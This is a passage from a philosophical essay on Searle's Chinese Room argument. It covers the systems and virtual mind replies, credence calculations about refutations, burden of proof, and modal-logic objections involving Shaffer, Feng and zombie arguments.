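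Some critics also doubt the operator's report. Larry Hauser (2002) accused Searle of moving too quickly from "it seems to me quite obvious that I understand nothing" to the conclusion that he really understands nothing. People normally know whether they understand a language, but perhaps not in such an abnormal case.

Damper gives a more ordinary example, which he credits in part to Schank's colleague Robert Abelson. As a child, Damper learned his multiplication tables by rote. The more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt that he understood multiplication, and it is hard to say when he stopped merely following rules. But he had a teacher who encouraged him to engage with the problems, while nobody even tells the operator that he is answering questions.

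Harnad replied that it makes sense to speak of unconscious understanding only in small doses, as when your fingers dial a phone number you can't recall. He thought that exchanging letters with a pen pal for a lifetime without knowing what any of them meant would be more like sleepwalking than understanding. He may well be right about how we use the word. Pinker accuses Searle of only exploring facts about the English word "understand", which people hesitate to apply unless the usual conditions hold, and he thinks nothing of scientific importance depends on it.

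Damper himself thinks that Searle leaves out too much. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls this undersupposing, which means describing a thought experiment so thinly that readers fill in the gaps differently and then disagree about the result. Searle doesn't explain how the program works or how it would handle a question like "What did I ask you before the last question?" He couldn't have, since nobody in 1980 knew how to write such a program. He asks us to agree about what it would be like to carry out the program in one's head, which no human being could do. Damper thinks that Searle didn't know what that would be like and that we don't either.

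### Distrust in both directions

If the intuition that the room understands nothing is unreliable, intuitions that some machine does understand may be unreliable too. Searle dismissed some of these in 1980. People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, and that an adding machine knows how to add but not how to divide. Searle thought that such talk proves nothing. He explained that we find it natural to describe our tools as if they had purposes of their own because they are extensions of our purposes.

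His explanation has the same structure as the luminous room argument. An intuition is evidence for a claim only if we would be less likely to have it were the claim false. The man with the magnet would see a dark room whether or not light consists of electromagnetic waves, so the darkness is no evidence against Maxwell's theory. Likewise, we would say that the door knows when to open whether or not doors know anything. If the Chinese Room would seem empty of understanding whether or not strong AI is true, that impression is no evidence against strong AI. But the people outside, who read the fluent answers, would also think that somebody in there understands Chinese in either case, so their impression is no evidence for strong AI.

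So a critic can't reject the first impression on these grounds and keep the second. According to the Encyclopedia, Paul Thagard (2013) proposes that every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one. Pinker cites a science fiction story in which aliens discover that our heads are full of meat and refuse to believe that we think. The aliens are wrong, which shows that a species can make this mistake about creatures unlike itself, but not that we are making it about the room. Damper is consistent here, since he considers Copeland's kidnapping no better than the Chinese Room.

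I would not go quite that far about Copeland. 

A single exception makes a general principle false, and the brain's handling of cricket balls is a real process that scientists can study, however odd the kidnapping may be. Cole's example also rests partly on the known fact that people understand English and single neurons don't. Facts like these show that a whole can understand what its parts do not. They don't show which wholes understand, or support the claim that a man, a rule book and a pile of paper form a whole that does.

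Distrusting every intuition about understanding would go too far, because without some clear cases, such as your understanding of this sentence, nobody could have evidence that a machine understands either. Ned Block, one of the first to press the systems reply, thought that intuitions sometimes have to give way to a good theory, for instance if science showed that certain robots and human beings belong to the same natural kind. But then the theory, not the unreliability of Searle's intuition, would be the reason to believe that the robots understand.

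### Undercutting and rebutting

The American philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason for believing something. Suppose a wall looks red to you, so you believe it is red. If you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, its looking red is no longer a good reason for your belief, because a white wall would look red too. Pollock called this new information an undercutting defeater. It leaves open what colour the wall is. If the painter tells you she painted the wall white, you have a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think your belief is false.

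Copeland and the Churchlands undercut Searle's argument. If Copeland is right, the operator's failure to understand Chinese doesn't establish that the system fails to understand it. If the Churchlands are right, the apparent absence of understanding in the room doesn't establish that syntax is insufficient for semantics. To rebut Searle's conclusion, someone would have to give a reason to think that a program is sufficient for understanding.

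As with the dolphins, a bad argument for a conclusion does not show that the conclusion is false. If it did, you could refute any claim by inventing a bad argument for it. You could refute the claim's negation the same way, and so prove the claim both true and false.

Harnad begins his essay with a remark by the historian J. H. Hexter that if a sign on the cliffs of Dover says "To London" and points south, out to sea, it helps to tear it down, even if travellers still don't know the right road. Harnad had in mind Searle's attack on the computational theory of mind, but the remark applies equally to refuting Searle's own argument, which can be useful without showing whether strong AI is true.

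### An illustrative calculation

The difference is easier to see with credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. The numbers here are illustrative, and "strong AI" means program sufficiency.

Suppose your credence in strong AI is 0 if Searle's argument is sound, since a sound argument has a true conclusion, and 0.5 if it is unsound. You are 80 percent confident that it is sound. Your overall credence in strong AI is then:

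0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

Now a critic convinces you that the argument is unsound. Your credence rises from 0.1 to 0.5. This is a large change, and it may feel as if you had discovered strong evidence for strong AI, but you have only removed an objection. The refutation can't take you above 0.5, because that was your credence on the assumption that the argument is unsound. People with other starting points end up elsewhere:

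| Credence if the argument is unsound | Credence when 80% confident that it is sound | Credence after a refutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Somebody who never gave the argument any weight should not change their mind at all when it fails.

The calculation assumes that you learn only that the argument is unsound, but how it fails can matter too. If a critic proved that syntax is sufficient for semantics, your credence in strong AI should rise well above 0.5, though the critic would then have given a positive argument as well as a refutation. The Churchlands, by contrast, allow that syntax may not be sufficient for semantics, in which case the 1984 argument could be sound without anyone knowing it. If they persuade you, your credence should return to what it was before you heard about the Chinese Room.

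A refutation also makes less difference to the weaker claim that some digital computer could understand. Even a sound Chinese Room argument wouldn't rule that claim out, so your credence in it might be 0.4 if the argument is sound and 0.7 if it isn't. If you were 80 percent confident that the argument is sound, your credence would be 0.46, and a refutation would raise it to 0.7.

### When failed disproofs are evidence

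Repeated failure to disprove something can be evidence that it is true. Nobody will ever find a sound disproof of strong AI if it is true, but somebody might have found one by now if it is false. The absence of a disproof is more likely if strong AI is true, so it should raise credence in strong AI at least slightly.

How much it should do so depends on how likely a disproof would have been. Suppose you start at 0.5, and you think that if strong AI were false, there is a probability of 0.3 that somebody would have soundly disproved it by now. The probability that there is no disproof is then 1 if strong AI is true and 0.7 if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, your new credence is:

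(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.5 / 0.85 ≈ 0.59

Replacing 0.3 with 0.05 gives only about 0.51, while replacing it with 0.9 gives about 0.91. Mathematicians who have spent decades looking for an error in a short proof would probably have found it, so their failure is strong evidence that the proof is correct. It is much less clear that philosophers would have found a disproof of strong AI if one existed.

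The size of the literature is a poor guide to this probability. Pinker counted well over a hundred articles on the Chinese Room by the mid-1990s, but they all concern a single attempted disproof. Other attempts to show that mechanism or computation can't produce a mind include Leibniz's thought experiment about walking through a thinking machine as large as a mill and Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Leibniz and Searle both rely on our failure to find a mind when we look at the working parts. If that intuition is unreliable, both arguments fail for the same reason, so the second failure adds little evidence to the first. Harnad would also deny that every attempt has failed, since he thinks Searle discredited the view that the mind is nothing but computation.

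The same reasoning applies to failed proofs. Suppose that nobody has soundly proved strong AI either, and that if it were true, the probability that somebody would have proved it by now would be 0.3. The absence of a proof then counts against strong AI as much as the absence of a disproof counts in its favour, and your credence goes back to 0.5.

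## Replies that say something other than the operator understands

Roger Schank was unclear about what did the understanding in his work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the title of a paper he published in 1978 credits his group's computer with understanding, but in the text he credits the program, SAM. These are different claims, because a computer is one physical object, while many computers can run the same program. People who give the most common replies to Searle start from this distinction. They agree that the operator understands no Chinese, and add that nobody should have expected him to.

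According to the systems reply, the whole room (the operator, the rules and the records together) understands Chinese. According to the virtual mind reply, the running program creates a new mind, distinct from both the operator and the room, that understands Chinese.

Each reply can be read modestly, as saying that if anything in the room understands Chinese, it doesn't have to be the operator, or boldly, as saying that something in the room does understand Chinese. Critics of the Chinese Room often move from the modest claim to the bold one, although the bold one needs far more support.

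### The whole room

In Searle's statement of the systems reply, the operator has a large ledger of rules in front of him, a lot of scratch paper, and "data banks" of Chinese symbols. The reply's many defenders include Ned Block, Georges Rey and John Haugeland. In 1986 Rey compared the operator to a computer's central processing unit, which carries out the instructions but which nobody expects to understand a story by itself.

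Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, made a related point about levels in 1988. She argued that people understand English and their brains make this possible, but that it is a mistake to say the brain itself understands English. She also noted that the operator, unlike a central processing unit, is a conscious agent. Searle therefore asks us to look at the process from a point of view that nobody occupies in an ordinary computer.

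Daniel Dennett argued along the same lines in an exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books. Searle had said that the bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett answered that nobody thinks they do, because the claim is about the powers of the whole system. Dennett had earlier said that he understands English but his brain doesn't, which Searle found as implausible as someone insisting that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. Searle is right about digestion, but a woman can be married without any of her organs being married. The two men disagree about whether understanding is more like digestion or marriage in this respect.

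The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further in 2002, saying that a system with the apparent ability to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese". He accused Searle of contradicting himself by describing a machine that speaks Chinese without understanding it. This is a contradiction only if "speaking Chinese" implies understanding, and Searle can say instead that the machine only produces Chinese sentences.

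Searle answered the systems reply by having the operator memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that no part of the system is outside him. Cole (1984) and Block (1998) denied that this makes him identical with the system. They thought it would be more like a case of multiple personality, with two persons in one head, one who speaks only English and one who speaks only Chinese. The English speaker's ignorance of Chinese would then be no evidence about what the other person understands.

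### A mind made by the program

From the start, the virtual mind reply makes this second person its main candidate for who understands Chinese. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested it when Searle's paper first appeared, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. They held that Searle attacked the wrong claim and should have asked whether the running computer *creates* understanding of Chinese, regardless of who or what has it.

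A single video game console can run one character who is clever and speaks Chinese and another who is dim and speaks only English. The console can't be both clever and dim, so these traits belong to the characters.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, took two names from Stevenson's novel. Mr. Hyde is the man who carries out the program in his head, and Dr. Jekyll is the process he carries out. McCarthy agreed that Hyde understands no Chinese but claimed that Jekyll does, "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met". That qualification keeps the claim close to the modest reading.

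Nine years later, McCarthy (1989) was bolder in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*. He assumed that the rules could pass a Chinese Turing test without relying on keyword tricks, and wrote that "Man2 knows Chinese and Man1 doesn't." Man1 is the operator's usual personality, and Man2 is the personality of the process he is running. McCarthy thought this situation was common in computing, where a program called an interpreter reads and carries out another program's instructions. The interpreter may contain nothing about chess while the program it runs plays chess well. He suggested that the situation seems strange to us because people don't ordinarily run several independent minds. If they did, he wrote, we might have to say that Searle3 wrote the famous paper, while Searle1 and Searle2 disagreed with it and almost kept him from mailing it.

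Haugeland also came to describe it this way. Searle asks what it would be like for him to carry out, consciously and in his own mind, the operations that are supposed to produce *another* mind. Haugeland answers that Searle would merely be the implementer, and his ignorance of Chinese would be irrelevant. Tim Maudlin, citing Minsky as well as Sloman and Croucher, wrote in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities". This is the modest reading, because Maudlin doesn't claim that there are two minds in the room.

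### Cole's Chinese and Korean speakers

David Cole, who developed the virtual mind reply in most detail, begins by complaining that Searle says too little about the conversation. Schank's programs could answer a few questions about what a customer did in a restaurant. A program that passes an unrestricted Turing test must also handle questions such as "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The answers won't give Searle's height, breakfast or politics. If another operator took over at lunchtime and followed the same rules, the person who seems to be answering would still have the same height and the same opinion of Mao.

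Cole infers that if running the program creates understanding, then a person other than the operator understands, and that person's beliefs and desires come from the program and its database.

In 1991 he added a second language. Imagine that one program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. To fill in the example, suppose that the Chinese answers seem to come from a young cook in Chengdu who has never been abroad, and the Korean answers from a retired teacher in Busan who can't cook. Each has memories and opinions that the other lacks, and each denies knowing the other's language. The argument then goes roughly like this:

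1. If there is a mind behind the Chinese answers, it understands Chinese and no Korean.
2. If there is a mind behind the Korean answers, it understands Korean and no Chinese.
3. Nothing can both understand Korean and not understand it, so these would be two different minds.
4. There is only one operator and only one system, and neither can be identical with two different minds.
5. There is no reason to identify the operator or the system with one of the minds and not the other, so neither mind is the operator or the system.

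Cole concludes that minds and persons are more abstract than the physical systems that realise them. His argument therefore counts against the systems reply as well as against Searle.

Steps 1 and 2 take the answers at face value, which a defender of the systems reply could refuse to do. A bilingual novelist can write one character who speaks only Chinese and another who speaks only Korean, and their dialogue is no evidence of two minds besides hers. Perhaps the system likewise understands both languages and plays two characters who each deny understanding both. Cole could reply that we already know the novelist's understanding is behind her characters' dialogue. The understanding behind the room's answers can't be the operator's, since he knows neither language. But it might be the programmers', or there might be none.

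The example therefore strongly supports the modest reading, since it shows why the operator is unlikely to be the one who understands Chinese. It supports the bold reading much less, because steps 1 and 2 are both conditional and the example doesn't show that either mind exists.

### How much each reading has to establish

Cole takes strong AI to claim that some program creates a mind that understands Chinese wherever it runs. To refute this with a counterexample, Searle needs a case in which somebody runs the program and nothing comes to understand Chinese. The operator can testify only that he himself doesn't understand it, which leaves open whether something else does.

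The modest reading is enough to show that the operator's report leaves open whether something else understands. A critic who relies on this reading doesn't have to believe in the second mind or explain what produces minds. Having the operator memorise the rules doesn't settle the question, because he would still be reporting only on himself.

The bold reading requires a theory of which things understand, because the operator forms a whole with his shoes as much as with his ledger. Searle objected that too many things would turn out to have minds, and one of his examples was his stomach. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that at some level of description it processes information, with food as the input. Defenders of the bold reading will reply that stomachs don't hold conversations, but they then have to explain why conversation, or the process behind it, matters.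 Functionalism is the usual candidate for such a theory.

McCarthy gave a partial answer of his own, objecting to Searle's remark that one could equally well read the Chinese symbols as chess moves or stock-market predictions. In a simple substitution cipher, where each letter is replaced with another throughout, an English message longer than about 20 letters usually has only one solution. Chinese would need a longer text, but McCarthy was sure that a few hundred characters would be enough. If someone reads the character for "dog" as "IBM", they have to read it that way every time it appears, and the stock-market reading soon stops making sense.

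McCarthy then imagined a scientist who examines the running program's memory and interprets parts of it as beliefs about the world and goals for the conversation. If the scientist can explain most of the system's behaviour by assuming that it does what it believes will achieve its goals, McCarthy thought a substantially different interpretation would be about as likely to work as all the air in a room is to collect at one end.

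Even if McCarthy is right about this, a Chinese novel also has only one sensible reading, and a novel understands nothing. The scientist's system differs from a novel because its supposed beliefs and goals explain what it does. But McCarthy's argument still depends on the claim that having states that fit such an explanation amounts to having beliefs. He called it "optional" to say that the system really has them, and added that we have no better basis for ascribing mental states to one another.

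### Harnad's periscope and Penrose's India

In the late 1980s Harnad joined an internet discussion group to criticise Searle's Chinese Room argument, but he found the other objections to it so bad that he spent his time defending it. He met the systems reply most often.

His main objection concerns what he calls "Searle's Periscope". Normally nobody can look inside something else to check whether it has a mind. But computationalists say that mental states are just computational states, and that the same program produces the same mental states in any machine. If so, Searle can get into the machine's computational state by running its program himself, and check whether he understands Chinese. He finds that he doesn't. Since every machine running the program would have the same mental states, none of them understands Chinese either.

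A defender of the virtual mind reply can accept that all these machines are equivalent. On the bold reading, each of them creates a mind that understands Chinese, and Searle creates one too when he runs the program. He takes the place of the hardware and can look only into his own mind, where he would find no understanding of Chinese whether or not a second mind existed. The periscope works only if any mental states the program produces must belong to whoever runs it, and the reply denies this.

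Harnad also considers the second mind an ad hoc invention. He can't believe that memorising and manipulating many meaningless symbols would induce a second personality, and he says that such speculation could save even creationism. But the second mind isn't quite ad hoc, because it follows directly from the claim that every run of the program creates understanding. A creationist who says that God planted the fossils, by contrast, is adding something that his theory did not predict. Harnad can still reasonably count such a strange consequence against any theory that has it, though how heavily it counts depends on how good the evidence for the theory is.

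The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose raised a similar objection in 2002. He imagined a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and found it very implausible that carrying out the algorithm should involve "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" with no effect on a person's own consciousness. The understanding would not be disembodied in the usual sense, since it would depend on everything the people did. It is also not obvious why it should affect their consciousness. If Cole is right about his imaginary conscious neurons, they could produce an English speaker without noticing anything. Penrose's doubt about the bold reading is reasonable, but his objection doesn't apply to a critic who claims only that the workers' reports don't settle whether there is understanding.

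The Stanford Encyclopedia also mentions that Christian Kaernbach (2005) reported negative results from an empirical test of the virtual mind theory. These results count against a virtual mind only to the extent that the test would have detected one, and judging that also requires a theory of what virtual minds do.

### Begging the question

An argument begs the question if one of its premises restates the conclusion or would be accepted only by someone who already accepts the conclusion. In 1980 Searle wrote that the systems reply "simply begs the question by insisting without argument" that the system understands. The only ground he could find for the reply was that the operator passes the Turing test, and the adequacy of that test was one of the points in dispute.

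Shaffer agrees with Searle about this, although he thinks the Chinese Room argument fails. He considers two versions of the systems reply. In one, the operator knows Chinese in some sense, and in the other the room knows it and the operator doesn't. In both, the critic's only reason for saying that the operator or the room knows Chinese is that the symbol manipulation has the same formal structure as a native speaker's. This will persuade only people who already think such structure is enough for knowing Chinese.

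Shaffer makes the same charge against Searle. Searle can't declare it a logical truth that syntax is insufficient for semantics, because that is what the story of the room was meant to establish. He could start from the weaker claim that the operator lacks a Chinese speaker's mental states. But then he also needs the premise that if the operator lacks them, syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Shaffer finds no substantive argument for that premise in Searle's work. The Churchlands had made much the same complaint with their luminous room.

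Searle answers the suggestion that a subsystem inside the person might understand by saying that someone could run the right program with the right results and still not understand, "and hence" that the same goes for all the systems inside that person. His critics dispute this inference from the person to the person's parts.

Both charges seem right to the extent that each side asserts its full conclusion without further argument. The modest reading avoids the charge, as Copeland's logical reply does, because it takes no position on whether anything in the room understands.

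Defenders of the bold reading can also resist Searle's argument if they have good independent evidence for strong AI. Searle reasons that if strong AI is true, something in the room understands Chinese, and since nothing there does, strong AI is false. They could accept his conditional but conclude from their evidence that something in the room does understand Chinese, however odd that seems. Similarly, people once took the apparent stillness of the ground as proof that the Earth doesn't move, but astronomers who had good evidence that it moves concluded that we travel around the sun at about 30 kilometres a second without feeling it.

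### The burden of proof

Unlike a criminal court, which has to reach a verdict, philosophers can leave a question open, so they don't need a rule about who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The sensible rule for them is that people should support whatever they assert, and the Chinese Room dispute contains several different assertions.

Defenders of strong AI hold program sufficiency, the claim that, for some program, it is impossible for anything to run it without giving rise to understanding. They therefore have to rule out every exception, including rooms, beer cans and stadiums full of students. To refute them, Searle has to show only that each program has one possible exception. Denying the weaker claim that some digital computer could understand would require ruling out every body, history and kind of hardware, which Searle did not try to do.

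Someone who asserts a possibility also needs an argument. If a critic says that, for all Searle knows, the system understands Chinese, Searle can answer that the critic doesn't know that it does. Both may be right, but neither has shown what is really possible. Before a mathematician has checked whether a very large number is prime, it may or may not be prime for all she knows, yet one of these is impossible.

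The critic's remark still shows that Searle hasn't proved his case, because a proof would have ruled out the alternative, but it doesn't show that a program could be sufficient for understanding. Shaffer says that functionalists can defuse the argument "by merely asserting" that syntax may be sufficient for semantics. The assertion is enough if they mean only that Searle hasn't ruled this out, but they need an argument if they mean that it is really possible.

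Someone who withholds judgement doesn't need a theory of understanding, but she does have to explain why the evidence leaves the question open. Otherwise she could withhold judgement about adding machines too. She also can't treat her caution as support for strong AI, as some critics in effect do. When Searle asks why he should believe that the system understands, they answer that he hasn't shown that it doesn't, and later they speak as though they had established that it does.

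### Whether either side has a default

Searle's side might claim that we should presume there is no understanding until somebody shows that there is. Most collections of objects understand nothing, and we would need a very good reason to believe that the contents of a desk drawer did. But the room, unlike the drawer, can discuss anything in fluent Chinese. What we know about objects that can't converse is a poor guide to a system that can, so the presumption is much weaker for the room.

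Searle's opponents might claim that we should presume that anything that converses like a person understands, until somebody shows that it doesn't. Searle accepted this presumption for lifelike robots, but only as long as we didn't know that a formal program explained their behaviour.

It is disputed whether knowing that the room runs a program should make us stop attributing understanding to it. A complete explanation of your conversation in terms of neurons would not show that you failed to understand it. An explanation in terms of a program would therefore show a lack of understanding only if running a program, unlike the activity of neurons, doesn't produce understanding. Searle would say that we know brains produce understanding and don't know this about programs. This difference is real, so McCarthy goes too far when he says that we have no better evidence that Searle knows English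 than that the room knows Chinese. We know that Searle has a brain like ours and learned English much as other people do. We therefore have less evidence of understanding in the room than in Searle, but this isn't evidence that the room doesn't understand.

A claim can't be more probable than one it implies. Program sufficiency implies that some digital computer could understand, so anyone who is 60 percent confident that some computer could understand can be at most 60 percent confident in program sufficiency. This limit doesn't depend on the Chinese Room argument, and it doesn't determine how confident anyone should be that some computer could understand.

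## Whether a consistent description proves possibility

Shaffer argues that syntax may be sufficient for semantics by describing a world in which it is. He finds no contradiction in the description and concludes that such a world could exist. If this argument works, it would be the shortest route from refuting Searle to showing that strong AI is possible, because nobody would have to build a machine or work out what understanding is.

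### Shaffer's world

Shaffer first writes out the story of the room as an argument. Premise 1 is that the operator knows no Chinese. Premises 2 to 6 say that he knows English, follows English instructions for handling Chinese strings, and can't be told apart from a fluent speaker by his answers. Lightly reworded, the rest goes:

7. If 1 to 6 are jointly possible, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content.
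8. 1 to 6 are jointly possible.
9. So syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

Shaffer accepts 8 and sees no point in disputing 1 to 6, because Searle stipulates them. That leaves 7. Shaffer takes it to commit Searle to the claim that there is no possible world, meaning no complete way things could have been, in which 1 to 6 are true and the operator knows Chinese. Nobody could deny this claim as worded, because according to 1 the operator knows no Chinese. Shaffer presumably means that there is no possible world in which anyone comes to know Chinese by doing what 2 to 6 describe.

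Shaffer then imagines a world much like ours in which the laws of nature also allow meaning to emerge from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. In that world, an operator whose program is too simple understands no Chinese, however fluent his answers, but he would understand it if the program were rich enough. Shaffer finds "nothing in the least contradictory" about this. Liquidity and chaotic behaviour also emerge from simpler things, and he sees no reason why emergent meaning should be any stranger. He adds in a footnote that this world may be the actual one.

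### "Not always" and "never"

Nute (2011) replied in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids* that Shaffer had misread the premise. Feng (2020), in *On a Modal Version of the Chinese Room Argument*, reports Nute as saying that Searle claims syntax does "not always" produce semantics, whereas Shaffer takes him to claim that it "never" does.

Let ◇ mean "it is metaphysically possible that" and ¬ mean "not". The relevant claims are then:

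- What Searle needs: ◇(syntax ∧ ¬semantics)
- What Shaffer attributes to him: ¬◇(syntax ∧ semantics)
- What Shaffer's world supports: ◇(syntax ∧ semantics)

Shaffer's world contradicts the claim he attributes to Searle, but not the claim Searle needs. Similarly, if one resident of France speaks no French, then living in France is not sufficient for speaking French, even if there is a village where everybody speaks it.

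Feng agrees with Nute about what premise 7 says, but thinks Nute went too far in concluding that the argument has no logical hole. Even if Shaffer misread the premise, it could still be false. Defenders of the systems reply, for instance, would reject 7 without mentioning emergence, because they think 1 to 6 could all be true while the room as a whole understands Chinese.

### Damper's five premises

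In 2006 Damper had put Searle's argument into a form that does contain something like a "never". He used a scheme for thought experiments by Sorensen, which Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, explain. In words, the five premises are:

1. Strong AI is true.
2. If strong AI is true, then a certain statement *I* is necessarily true.
3. If *I* were true and Searle ran the program by hand, passing for a native speaker, he would understand Chinese.
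4. It is impossible that Searle understands Chinese.
5. It is possible that Searle runs the program by hand and passes for a native speaker.

Mulder and Muller describe *I* only as the implementation of the Chinese program. For the argument to work, *I* has to be a statement, such as "whoever runs this program thereby understands Chinese". Premise 4 also needs a charitable reading. Searle could have learned Chinese by taking lessons, so the premise must mean that he couldn't understand it just by running the program.

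The five premises are supposed to be inconsistent, so everyone has to reject at least one. Searle rejects 1. Defenders of the systems reply can reject 2, because they deny that strong AI credits the operator with understanding. Someone who suspects the operator would understand Chinese rejects 4, and someone who thinks no human being could run such a program rejects 5.

If Shaffer's world is possible, and an operator there could come to understand Chinese by running a rich enough program, then premise 4 is false. But Searle doesn't need premise 4. He needs only the claim that he *could* run the program without understanding Chinese, because strong AI, on this reading, implies that he couldn't. Shaffer's world therefore undermines Damper's version of the argument but not this simpler one.

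Mulder and Muller found a different gap, which is that all five premises can be true together. They use David Lewis's theory of statements about what would happen if something were the case. On this theory, such a statement is true by default if no world relevantly similar to ours makes its "if" part true. Perhaps every world in which a man runs a Chinese program by hand is too different from ours to count. Premise 3 would then be true by default, and it would no longer follow that Searle could understand Chinese. Mulder and Muller close the gap with an extra premise to the effect that 3 is not true merely by default. Searle could also close it by claiming that *I* and his running the program together *necessarily* imply that he understands. Either way, the gap is in how the scheme represents the argument, and closing it doesn't show whether the room contains understanding.

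### What an extra law would establish

If Shaffer's world is possible and some program is rich enough for that world's law to apply to it, then lawful sufficiency is true in that world. Program sufficiency doesn't follow, because the same program could run in a world without the law.

Shaffer says his world differs from ours only in having the extra property. If so, a machine in our world could presumably run the program without any meaning emerging, which is the counterexample Searle wants. If the two worlds are the same, as the footnote allows, then the law holds here, but someone would have to find evidence for it.

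The comparison with liquidity doesn't help either. The molecules of water and the forces between them are enough to make it liquid, without any further law. If meaning arose from syntax in the same way, Shaffer's extra law would be unnecessary, and there would be no possible world with the syntax but without the meaning. That is a much stronger claim than the one Shaffer defends, and it is the claim Searle denies.

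If the laws of nature could not have been different, a law connecting a program with understanding would hold in every possible world. But then describing such a law consistently would not be enough to show that it is possible. Keith Frankish (2007) points out in *The anti-zombie argument* that making the laws of nature metaphysically necessary amounts to denying that whatever we can clearly conceive is possible. Shaffer relies on a very similar principle when he moves from "not contradictory" to "possible".

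### Water that is not H₂O

Water without hydrogen seems to be a counterexample to the inference from "not contradictory" to "possible". The description contains no contradiction, but if water is H₂O by its nature, no possible world contains such water.

Chalmers's answer to this example, as Frankish summarises it, is that someone who imagines water without hydrogen has conceived of something possible but given it the wrong name. There could be a colourless, odourless, drinkable liquid that isn't H₂O, but it wouldn't be water. Damper doubts that another compound could even pass for water, because the same laws everywhere determine a compound's observable properties from its composition. His objection works against Chalmers only if those laws could not have been different.

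Readers could make the same mistake about Shaffer's world by imagining machines that answer questions sensibly and taking the answers to be meaningful when they only appear to be. Searle's readers could make the opposite mistake by imagining a room whose operator notices no understanding and concluding that the room contains none.

Chalmers thinks consciousness is an exception, because anything with the features by which we identify conscious experience *is* conscious experience, or is at least just as puzzling. Understanding is less clearly an exception, since a student can feel that she understands a proof and discover in the exam that she doesn't.

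A description in which nobody has found a contradiction may still contain one. Feng's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has derived a contradiction from it or from its denial, yet one of the two is impossible. When Shaffer says that there is nothing contradictory about emergent meaning, he may only be reporting that he hasn't found a contradiction.

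### Possibly necessary

Program sufficiency raises a special difficulty, because it is itself a claim about what is necessary. S5 is a standard system of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. In S5, what is possible or necessary doesn't vary from one possible world to another. This gives the principle:

◇□*p* → □*p*

If *p* is possibly necessary, then it is necessary. Suppose *p* is necessary in some possible world. Then *p* is true in every world that is possible from there. Those are the same worlds that are possible from here, so *p* is necessary here too.

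Feng applies this to the Chinese Room. If it is possible that syntax necessarily brings semantics with it, then syntax does necessarily bring semantics with it. Feng speaks of syntax in general, so extending the point to program sufficiency takes some further steps:

1. Suppose it is possible that some program necessarily gives rise to understanding wherever it runs.
2. Then there is a possible world with such a program. Call the program *P*.
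3. *P* also exists in our world.
4. Whatever is necessary in that world is necessary in ours.
5. So *P* necessarily gives rise to understanding wherever it runs.

Step 3 assumes that programs exist in every possible world. This is plausible if a program is an abstract sequence of instructions, which exists, as numbers may, whether or not anybody has written it down. Step 4 is the S5 assumption, which philosophers reject if they think that what is possible could have been different. The argument also assumes that "runs" and "understanding" mean the same in both worlds. *P* might run in the other world but be too large for any computer in ours, so a useful conclusion also needs the assumption that a computer here could run it.

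If these assumptions hold, anyone who grants that program sufficiency is possible must also grant that it is true. Someone who is 20 percent confident that it is true should be only 20 percent confident that it is metaphysically possible. The S5 principle doesn't apply when people say "it's possible" and mean only that they can't rule it out.

This leaves Shaffer with a dilemma. If his world merely has a law that connects syntax with meaning, that world may well be possible, but it doesn't refute Searle, because other worlds can have other laws. If syntax is *necessarily* sufficient for meaning in his world, its possibility would refute Searle, but nobody who agrees with Searle has any reason to accept that it is possible.

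Feng thinks that nobody can justify such a premise without already having evidence that the necessity holds, and anyone with that evidence doesn't need to argue from possibility. Some theists similarly argue that a perfect being who exists necessarily is possible, and therefore exists. An atheist who carelessly agrees that such a being is possible is then committed to its existence. But Feng's objection assumes that evidence for the possibility has to come from what we can coherently conceive, as it does for Shaffer.

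The same principle and assumptions also imply that if it is possible that no program is necessarily sufficient for understanding, then none is. So defenders of strong AI shouldn't casually grant this possibility either.

### Zombies and anti-zombies

Searle may still seem to have an advantage, because a reader can imagine a room in which a program runs and nothing understands without thinking about other possible worlds. According to Frankish, Chalmers argues that conceivability may be a guide only to possibilities of this kind, which concern what a single world contains, and not to claims about what is possible or necessary. We can test whether this advantage is real by looking at the dispute over zombies.

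A philosophical zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a human being that has no conscious experience. Few people, if any, believe that zombies exist, but many think they are conceivable. Chalmers argues that if zombies are conceivable, they are possible, and that if they are possible, consciousness is something over and above the physical. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, he defends reasoning from what we can know or conceive to what is possible, and from there to what exists, provided each step is taken carefully.

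Frankish answers with anti-zombies, which are also exact physical duplicates of us. They have no non-physical properties, but they have the same conscious experiences as we do. If anti-zombies are conceivable, then by the same reasoning they are possible. If they are possible, the physical facts about them are enough for consciousness. We share those facts, so our consciousness is physical too.

Zombies and anti-zombies can't both be possible, because the inhabitants of a world that is physically just like ours and contains nothing non-physical are either conscious or not. If both are conceivable, then conceivability doesn't guarantee possibility. Frankish's main aim was to show this conflict, and he didn't claim to have proved that consciousness is physical.

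Frankish asks us to imagine an anti-zombie world in which, for example, each conscious experience is identical to some brain event. The claim about necessity follows from this description but isn't part of it, so his argument avoids the problem with "possibly necessary".

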